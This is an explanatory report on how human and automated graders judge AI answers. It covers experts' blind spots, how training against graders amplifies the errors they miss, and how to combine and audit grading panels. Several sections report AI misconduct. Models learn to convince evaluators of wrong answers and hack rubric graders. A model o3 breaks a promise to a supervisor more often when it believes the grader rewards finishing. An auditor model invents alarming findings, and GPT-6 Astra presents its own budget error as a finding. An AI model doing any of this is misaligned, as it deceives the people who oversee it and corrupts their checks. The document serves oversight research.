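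People's confidence that their code is secure is also a poor guide to whether it is. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) summarises a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. The study compared people with and without an assistant, so it doesn't show whether security training would have corrected their confidence. An employer who needs someone to judge the security of AI code should give candidates a few programs to review, some with a planted vulnerability and some without, and give the results more weight than the training candidates list.

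## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy expert graders

The comparisons in medicine, law, mathematics and programming tested graders on fixed answers. When a developer trains a model on graders' verdicts, the answers change. Researchers call this optimizing against a grader, whether the developer adjusts the model to win approval or retrains it on approved answers. Errors that the grader catches become rarer because they get no reward, but training rewards the errors she misses as much as correct answers. If an expert catches nearly all errors except those of one kind, the trained model's remaining errors could therefore be mostly of that kind.

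### How an expert can lose her lead

Suppose a model answers parents' questions about feverish babies and makes two types of error. Type A answers get a medical fact wrong, and type B answers rely on a study that doesn't exist. At first, 80% of the wrong answers are type A and 20% are type B. Expert graders miss 10% of type A and 80% of type B, while novices miss 60% of type A and 70% of type B. These figures are invented.

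In 100 wrong answers, experts accept 8 of the 80 type A errors and 16 of the 20 type B errors, so their false acceptance rate is 24%. Two thirds of the wrong answers they accept are type B. If the developer retrains the model on accepted answers and it repeats the errors in the same proportions, two thirds of its next wrong answers will be type B as well. In general, the next share of error type *k* is

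(present share of *k* × grader's miss rate for *k*) / (grader's false acceptance rate).

The table follows two copies of the model, one trained against each group.

| Round | Type B share, expert-trained | Experts' false acceptance | Type B share, novice-trained | Novices' false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 20% | 62% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% | 23% | 62% |
| 3 | 94% | 76% | 25% | 63% |

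The experts are as skilled in round 3 as in round 1, but the model now makes few of the errors they are good at catching.

How fast a grader's false acceptance rate rises depends on how much her miss rates vary. Each round, it rises by the variance of her miss rates across the current wrong answers, divided by its current value. For the experts in round 1, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7², or about 0.078, and dividing by 0.24 gives the 33-point rise from 24% to 57%. The novices' two miss rates are only 10 points apart, so their false acceptance rate rises by less than half a point per round.

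With enough rounds of training, the share of wrong answers that graders accept approaches their highest miss rate, which is 80% for these experts and 70% for the novices. An ordinary test of graders measures their average miss rate on current answers, so it can't show how high that share will get.

If the experts' blind spot is milder, so that they miss 50% of type B instead of 80%, their false acceptance rises from 18% to 32% to 44% and can never exceed 50%. They still lose much of their lead over the novices but always stay ahead.

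### What the calculation leaves out

The table follows only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether correct ones become more common. Suppose that half of all answers are correct at first, that experts accept 90% of the correct ones and novices 80%, and that the developer retrains on everything each group accepts. With the original miss rates, 100 answers would break down as follows:

| Round | Wrong, expert-trained | Wrong and accepted by experts | Wrong, novice-trained | Wrong and accepted by novices |
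|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12 | 50 | 31 |
| 2 | 21 | 12 | 44 | 27 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 38 | 24 |

Training against experts now produces a much better model, with 14 wrong answers in 100 instead of 38. The experts' false acceptance rate still rises from 24% to 76%, because nearly all the remaining errors are the kind they tend to miss. A developer who looked only at that rate would think the training had gone badly, but the number of errors alone might not reveal that the experts had become almost useless as a check.

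*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyses this kind of selection with equations that biologists use for natural selection. The simplest version assumes that a grader accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. If she accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, training drives wrong answers towards zero, and her mistakes only slow this down. If she accepts a larger share of wrong answers, they take over. In experiments with a small model writing Python code, the turning point between these outcomes was where the equations predicted. However, these experiments used artificial grading errors added at set rates, whereas an expert's blind spot always concerns the same kind of answer.

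The effect of training on a blind spot depends on how often experts accept that error compared with correct answers to the same questions. For the hardest Python assertion that Kaufman and colleagues tested, programmers accepted the wrong version almost as often as the correct one, so training on those verdicts would barely favour the correct version.

Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training strengthens answers a model already produces but can't create new ones. It therefore also can't make correct answers more common on questions the model never gets right, and the first table is the better guide for those.

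Several other assumptions could make either table too gloomy or too hopeful:

- **Nobody corrects the graders.** A developer who noticed the invented studies could tell the experts to look them up, and their miss rate for type B would fall.
- **Errors of one type stay equally convincing.** Training could also produce better-disguised type A errors, which would make novices' false acceptance rise too.
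- **The reward follows the verdicts exactly.** A reward model only approximates them, and the main model may exploit its mistakes instead of the graders'.
- **Each round has its full effect.** Developers usually limit how far training can move a model, so "three rounds" doesn't correspond to any particular amount of real training.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether such training misleads people, using two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through Upwork, were experienced readers and native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students,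 all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test inputs. The researchers had first removed applicants who did badly or carelessly in a practice phase.

The training reward came from reward models and automated tests, not from these evaluators. For reading, the researchers used a reward model based either on earlier human judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

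| Task and reward | False acceptance before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The largest rise in reading was 24.1 points, and the rise in programming was 18.3 points. Both versions of the model had answered these questions wrongly, so harder questions don't explain the increase. The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three set-ups.

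Some of the changes look like selection for errors that evaluators miss. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash by reading past the end of a list, and after training the wrong programs contained fewer of these errors. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. On one problem, the trained model's program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer layout made its mistake easier to find.

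In a critique for ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued that faults in the training set-up may explain much of this. The training code cut the stories so short that nearly nine in ten excerpts lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't recognise a correct answer. In the programming task, the training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

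The critics then repeated the reading task with general preferences as the reward. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose during training, from about half to over 70%, reversing the original result. When they shortened the texts again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and ran no new human study, so their work doesn't show how convincing people would have found the errors the model still made with the full story.

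Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward was part of the design, because real graders with little time can't check every answer against a long text. They added that common training software also shortens texts, and that they never directly rewarded deceiving people. They accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended results.

Both results would make sense if training increases correct answers only when the model can find them and the reward can distinguish them from wrong ones. In the original reading task, the model rarely had the information it needed to be right, so training could improve little except its persuasiveness. After the repairs, it could earn more reward by being right. Wen and colleagues' own control run also supports this explanation, because when they rewarded true correctness instead, correct answers increased and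 false acceptance rose much less.

The size of the original effect is therefore a poor predictor of what happens in ordinary training, but the conditions that produced it are plausible. Experts who grade research-level proofs may be judging answers to questions the model can't solve, and they may not have time to check every step.

Neither side compared training against experts with training against novices. Wen and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they used only fairly capable evaluators and didn't vary their ability.

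### Training against weak and strong automated graders

No one appears to have published a study that trains the same model against expert and novice graders and compares the resulting errors. *REALM* (2026) uses labels from both good and bad annotators, but to train a text classifier. The classifier reached 93.5% accuracy on one dataset, although half the annotators did barely better than chance. However, it wasn't trained to write answers that annotators would approve. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes differences in annotators' expertise as a source of noise, meaning more or less random error. But if experts share a blind spot, the errors it causes aren't random, and collecting more of their verdicts won't average them out.

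The closest substitute compares two automated graders. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model to answer medical and science questions. Either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three more advanced models then graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

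The researchers measured the share of each grader's newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On a separate set of medical questions, the model trained against the weak grader improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained against the stronger grader kept improving.

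This suggests that a better grader can stay ahead of a weaker one throughout training. Both graders in the study made the same three kinds of mistake in similar proportions: they credited answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer hadn't stated, or accepted a loosely related point. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes of these kinds, but the mix hardly changed during training. This also counts against the selection model, because if one kind had been much easier to get past a grader, its share should have grown.

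However, these categories are broad, and they describe how the grader went wrong rather than what was wrong with the answer, so an invented study and a misplaced temperature limit could both count as "loosely related". The two graders are also both language models, which may differ mainly in skill, whereas a paediatrician and a parent also differ in what they look for.

Even the stronger grader had a problem that more skill wouldn't have solved. Training made answers more complete according to the criteria, but judges who didn't use the criteria found them less accurate, concise and relevant. These judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated grading. Paediatricians who had to grade from a checklist of points to include could cause the same problem even if they applied it without error.

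Another experiment looks more like the case in which experts lose their lead. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), an automated grader of mathematics answers did well on a fixed set but became exploitable once a model was trained against it. The model's accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that monitors used to penalise cheating may likewise catch it early in training but miss it later.

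### Whether training magnifies a grader's mistakes

Training doesn't always amplify false acceptances. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study, examined naturally occurring mistakes in the test suites used to check code. Training didn't amplify the mistakes in any of three model families, and in one family they tended to shrink. Rad and colleagues' equations predict this result because the tests, though too lenient, still passed correct programs more often than wrong ones. The study also warns that an average can hide particular weak points.

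Accepting wrong answers seems to harm training more than rejecting correct ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) degraded automated graders in seven ways and found that damage increased with grading error 2.3 times as steeply when the grader was too lenient as when it was too strict. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer a stricter grader for training than for one-off evaluation, provided the grader still accepts enough correct answers for the model to learn from.

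Two graders with the same false acceptance rate can also pose different risks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used 64 prompts and a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer for each. It varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the false acceptance rate constant, and found that sharing could both suppress and amplify exploitation. An employer of human graders therefore needs to know which errors they accept, as well as how many. For example, a paediatrician who never checks citations has a weakness that a model could learn to exploit on every question. The model would have to discover her gaps separately if she instead forgot a different fact about each illness.

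Style can be such a general trick. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When a judge scored its reports one at a time, the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations were harder to exploit. The judge was another model, but a human expert used to reading confident reports might also reward such reports.

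### Models that learn what their grader wants

In the selection model, errors spread because graders happen to miss them. A model that has learned what its grader rewards might adapt faster. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their behaviour to suit what they believe the grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other stated the reverse. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish.

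| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it had been told about the grader. Both versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The documents described an automated grader's preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can infer the preferences of human experts.

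The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Differences in the models or the amount of training could explain the different result.

If a model learned to recognise its graders, its errors could depend on who was reading. It might cite an invented study to a paediatrician who never checks references, but not to a parent who would look it up. Testing the model with parents would then reveal little about how it behaves with paediatricians. This is speculation, but it is a reason to write experiment questions that don't reveal who will grade the answers.

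### The missing experiment

The direct test would train copies of one model against experts and novices, then compare the errors they make. It could use medical questions with clear current guidelines, or programming problems with hidden tests. In the medical version:

1. **Measure miss rates first.** Give paediatricians and parents wrong answers of several types, along with correct ones. Publish the types and the selection model's predictions before training starts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring why a trait becomes common during training.
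2. **Train under equal conditions.** Use the same starting model, questions, time limits and number of verdicts for both groups, and repeat each training run several times. Train another copy on true correctness as a control. The reward models must see everything the graders see, or the dispute over Wen and colleagues' reading task will start again.
3. **Include questions of different difficulty.** The model should be able to answer some of them correctly at least occasionally and others hardly ever. Blind spots should do the most damage on the second group.
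4. **Collect new verdicts after each round.** Otherwise the later rounds will exploit mistakes in an old reward model, not mistakes that people still make.
5. **Grade with people who took no part in training.** New specialists and new parents should judge answers from every copy without knowing which copy wrote them. A separate panel should establish which answers are correct.
6. **Record the errors before and after.** Have people who don't know how each copy was trained classify *all* the wrong answers, not only the accepted ones. Report the number of wrong answers as well as how many each group accepts.

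The separate panel matters because even a better grader's approval can be misleading. *Checking the Checkers* describes models that trained against reasoning judges and then also fooled the stronger judge meant to catch them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that the training record alone can't show which accepted answers are wrong, because the grader's verdicts are compatible with different accounts of which ones are correct.

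With the original invented miss rates, the selection model predicts these results in round 3.

| Model | Wrong answers new specialists accept | Wrong answers new parents accept |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24% | 62% |
| Trained against specialists | 76% | 69% |
| Trained against parents | 28% | 63% |

If the results looked like this, specialists would be very good at catching wrong answers from a model trained against parents, but poor at catching them from a model trained against other specialists. If new specialists instead accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers from every copy, the training would not have exploited a weakness that specialists share. If the reward model gave high scores to errors that new specialists easily caught, that would suggest a fault in the reward model, not in the experts' judgment.

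The experiment would take a lot of grading time. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 judgments to train one of their reward models. At three minutes each, that many judgments would take about 425 hours, so two rounds of training would take each group about 850 hours, not counting any repeats.

A trial run with automated graders would cost much less than the test with paediatricians. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers give a grader a known bias and watch how a model learns to exploit it. In the trial run, one grader could ignore citations and another could accept wrong temperature limits. Researchers could follow the training with the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), in which the training judge and a stronger judge grade the same answers every 20 steps. The trial run would show whether the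 planned number of rounds is enough for a known blind spot to change the mix of errors. It couldn't show which blind spots paediatricians have, so the real test would still need paediatricians as graders.

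## Choosing and combining graders

A grader may be good at finding one kind of error and poor at finding another, so an employer should assign answers based on the knowledge needed to find the mistake, not on job title.

| What would expose the error | Invented example | Who should grade |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself, a quick search or a ready-made test | The reply cites a study that doesn't exist | Layperson with instructions |
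| Something the whole profession knows or can look up | The reply misstates a standard dose | Generalist |
| An exception, omission or difficult step known mainly to people who work on the subject | The reply suits most sick babies, but not one with this metabolic disorder | Specialist in that subject |
| Nothing the grader can name | The reply uses familiar terms, but she can't say how she would test its main claim | Someone else |

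A layperson told to look up every reference makes a check that only one of ten scientists made unprompted. Her approval means only that the answer passed that check. A generalist is often enough when the answer includes facts that contradict its conclusion. This was true of the written breast-imaging cases, where residents late in their training rejected most of the misleading risk estimates. Research-level work needs graders who specialize in its exact subject, which is why First Proof gave each solution to two or three such referees.

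Specialists also matter when the work looks finished. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an article that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from provided data. The article looked all right on the surface, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that the researcher who set the task would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

Graders should be free to decline to grade an answer. Suppose a physician who treats adults grades 100 wrong answers, 70 about adults and 30 about infants. She misses 20% of the errors about adults and 60% of those about infants, 32 in all. If she refers every infant answer to a paediatrician who misses 20% of the errors, the total falls to 20. If she recognises only half of the infant answers as beyond her expertise and refers just those, the total falls to 26.

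Paying graders per verdict discourages them from declining to judge an answer, so it is better to pay them for their time. The employer should count "can't judge" separately from a rejection and occasionally check which answers each grader declines, because some graders may avoid hard ones to protect their record.

### What a second expert adds

Suppose two experts read every answer, and the employer accepts it only if both approve. If each expert misses a share *m* of the wrong answers and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

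*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If two experts each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, 9% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 19.5% (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21). Of every 30 errors that one expert misses, the other then catches about 10, compared with 21 if the misses were independent.

Experts who never talk to each other can still miss the same errors if they share a blind spot. Suppose 80 of 100 wrong answers contain factual errors and 20 rely on invented citations. Each expert misses 20% of the factual errors and 75% of the invented citations, and their misses are independent within each kind. A clerk who knows nothing about the subject catches 90% of the invented citations by looking up the references.

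| Readers | Factual errors all miss | Invented citations all miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Two experts | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Three experts | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Two experts and the clerk | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Adding the clerk to two experts removes about ten more errors, and adding a third expert removes about five.

### What a stricter rule costs

Requiring every grader's approval also means rejecting more correct answers. The next table covers 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Each expert misses 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A layperson misses 60% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent of the experts'.

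| Rule for accepting an answer | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| One expert approves | 30 | 90 |
| Two experts approve, independent mistakes | 9 | 171 |
| Two experts approve, correlation of 0.5 | 20 | 131 |
| An expert and the layperson approve | 18 | 252 |
| Two of three experts approve, independent mistakes | 22 | 25 |

The layperson catches slightly more of the expert's misses than a second expert with correlated mistakes would, even though she is much worse at grading. But her veto rejects about 13 correct answers for each extra error it catches, compared with about four for the second expert's. It would be better to have her write down her objection and let the expert decide whether it is sound.

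An employer can apply the two-of-three rule cheaply by calling in the third expert only when the first two disagree, which happens on about a fifth of these answers. The rule nearly eliminates false rejections but gives up much of the protection against wrong answers. If a false acceptance does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, the two-of-three rule is slightly better than requiring two independent experts to approve. If it does 100 times as much harm, requiring both to approve leads to about half as much harm overall.

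### Whether varied panels catch more

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, measured how much combining radiologists' judgments improves accuracy. They took 101 radiologists' independent readings of 182 mammograms and used a computer to combine them into random groups. On average, a single radiologist caught 76.2% of the cancers and raised a false alarm for 33.6% of the women without cancer. The groups' results depended on how many votes were required to recall a patient. At one vote threshold, groups of five caught 86.1% of the cancers with about as many false alarms as a single reader. At another, they cut false alarms to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers as a single reader. The gains levelled off at around nine readers.

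If the radiologists' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of five would have caught 91% of the cancers and raised false alarms for only 21% of the women without cancer. The real groups did worse on both measures, even when the researchers adjusted the voting rule to favour one measure. The radiologists must have tended to misread the same mammograms.

The combined judgment of two or more people from outside a specialty can be more accurate than that of one specialist. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, analysed 1,572 teaching cases that doctors and medical students had solved online. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the person's or group's top three. On 166 specialty cases, individual specialists in the relevant field scored 66.3%, while pairs of people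 from outside the field scored 77.7% and groups of nine scored 85.5%.

The researchers didn't test a panel of specialists, so these results don't show that outsiders are better than one. Part of the pairs' advantage may also come from the scoring, because a pair could list three diagnoses and had more chances to be right than someone who listed only one. The larger groups' advantage is more secure, because groups of nine still beat individuals by about 20 points across all cases when each person and each group could name only one diagnosis.

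Mixing levels of training did little harm in that study. Groups of nine scored 85.6% overall, 86.2% without medical students and 82.1% without senior doctors, and these differences were not statistically significant. But the students weren't far behind the senior doctors, scoring 55.8% alone compared with 63.9%. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018), groups did better than their best member only if the members were similarly skilled, and when skills differed too much, it was better to rely on the best reader alone. A paediatrician and a parent should therefore not have equal votes on whether medical advice is right.

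No one appears to have compared panels of similar specialists, specialists from different subfields, and experts mixed with non-experts on the same wrong AI answers. Similar specialists probably catch the most errors that depend on detailed knowledge, but they are also the most likely to have learned the same outdated rule. When grading answers about feverish babies, a paediatrician and a pharmacist might miss fewer of the same errors than two paediatricians would, though the pharmacist would miss more errors about diagnosis. Non-experts seem most useful for narrow tasks, such as checking references or noticing that an answer doesn't define a fever.

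An employer could test this without convening panels. Ten paediatricians, ten pharmacists and ten parents would each grade the same replies alone, some correct and some with planted errors. A computer could then pair their verdicts, as Wolf and colleagues did, and count for each pair the errors that both graders missed and the correct replies that at least one rejected.

### When experts are the only standard

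A planted error gives graders something definite to find. Open-ended work may have no standard except expert opinion, and experts may disagree.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They had about six minutes to assess it alone and four more to discuss it with a partner, and could then revise their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside their pair only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%.

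Averaging in a second opinion didn't improve agreement between researchers. When they were strongly confident in a preference, it matched other researchers' preferences 59% of the time, and averaging their scores with a partner's gave 57%. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement either, which was 49% afterwards. But the preferences they were strongly confident in after discussion matched others' 68% of the time. Discussion may have helped them learn which of their judgments deserved confidence, though the 68% figure is based on only about 60 comparisons.

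To test AI models, the researchers kept 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident person had scored at least two points apart. They used that person's preference as the standard, and nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better. Other researchers' scores matched the standard an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model's matched it 60% of the time.

The 77% measures agreement, not accuracy. If one proposal in each pair was better, and the researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 87% of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, their accuracy would be lower.

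More careful reading would remove only some of the disagreement. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Baig and colleagues recommend assigning researchers proposals from their narrower areas of expertise.

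Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead judged AI work by whether it would accept the same work from an employee. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning research. Each model had one attempt and about as much context as a new hire would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of requirements for human work that the model's output met, and 100% would have meant that Epoch could automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

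Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in a November round, which included newer models, met the standard. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high place on the index didn't mean that Epoch would accept a model's work.

One mistake from the October round could easily fool a reader who had never run an experiment on language models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce (their token budget), so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

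Epoch wrote the requirements itself, so the scores show only whether Epoch would use the work. An error also doesn't lower the score if no requirement covers it. Even so, a list of requirements gives graders a clearer question than "Which is better?", and an employer who only needs to know whether work is usable should write such a list.

### Checking a panel while it works

A panel that did well when the employer hired it can get worse as graders tire or the model changes. The following routine is based on the findings on blind spots and training, and on common sense for anything they don't cover.

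1. **Hide known answers in every batch.** In a batch of 100, five could contain planted errors and five could be correct controls. Vary the kinds of error, and make some of the correct answers look unusual. Remove all ten before anyone trains a model on the verdicts.
2. **Track false acceptances and false rejections separately.** Do this for each grader and, where there are enough answers, for each kind of error. Five planted errors a week are too few to judge anyone by. After ten weeks, a measured miss rate of 30% still has a margin of error of about 13 points.
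3. **Have fresh specialists audit accepted answers.** They should never have graded for the project, and some should have trained elsewhere. Give them more time than the panel had, and mix in some rejected answers so that they can't guess the panel's verdict. If they find nothing wrong in 60 randomly chosen accepted answers, the true share of wrong ones is probably below 5%, provided they miss nothing themselves.
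4. **Estimate what the auditors miss.** Suppose two auditors work separately on the same answers. One finds eight errors, the other finds seven, and five are the same. If their misses are independent, there are about 8 × 7 / 5, or 11, errors in all. They have found ten between them, so about one remains. If they share a blind spot, there could be many more.
5. **Keep wrong answers from older models.** Slip a few into later batches. If graders still catch these but miss the current model's errors, the errors have probably become harder to spot, and the graders are no less careful than before.

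Several changes should make an employer suspect that the model has learned to fool the panel, though each could have a harmless cause.

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The panel accepts more answers | The model has improved | See whether auditors find a smaller share of wrong answers among those accepted |
| The panel catches as many planted errors as before, but auditors find more wrong answers | The auditors are stricter | Give the auditors correct controls too |
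| One kind of error makes up most of what auditors find | That kind was always common | Compare with audits of earlier models |
| Graders agree with one another more often | Their instructions are clearer | See whether they also catch more planted errors |
| Answers with long reference lists pass more often | Those answers are better | Show graders the same answers with and without the lists |

If the checks confirm that the panel is being fooled, the employer should stop training on the panel's verdicts for that kind of answer. Hiring more specialists with the same background would probably not fix the problem. If the errors are invented citations, a clerk can check the references. If catching the errors takes knowledge the panel lacks, those answers should go to someone who has it. The errors the auditors find can be used as the next set of planted errors.
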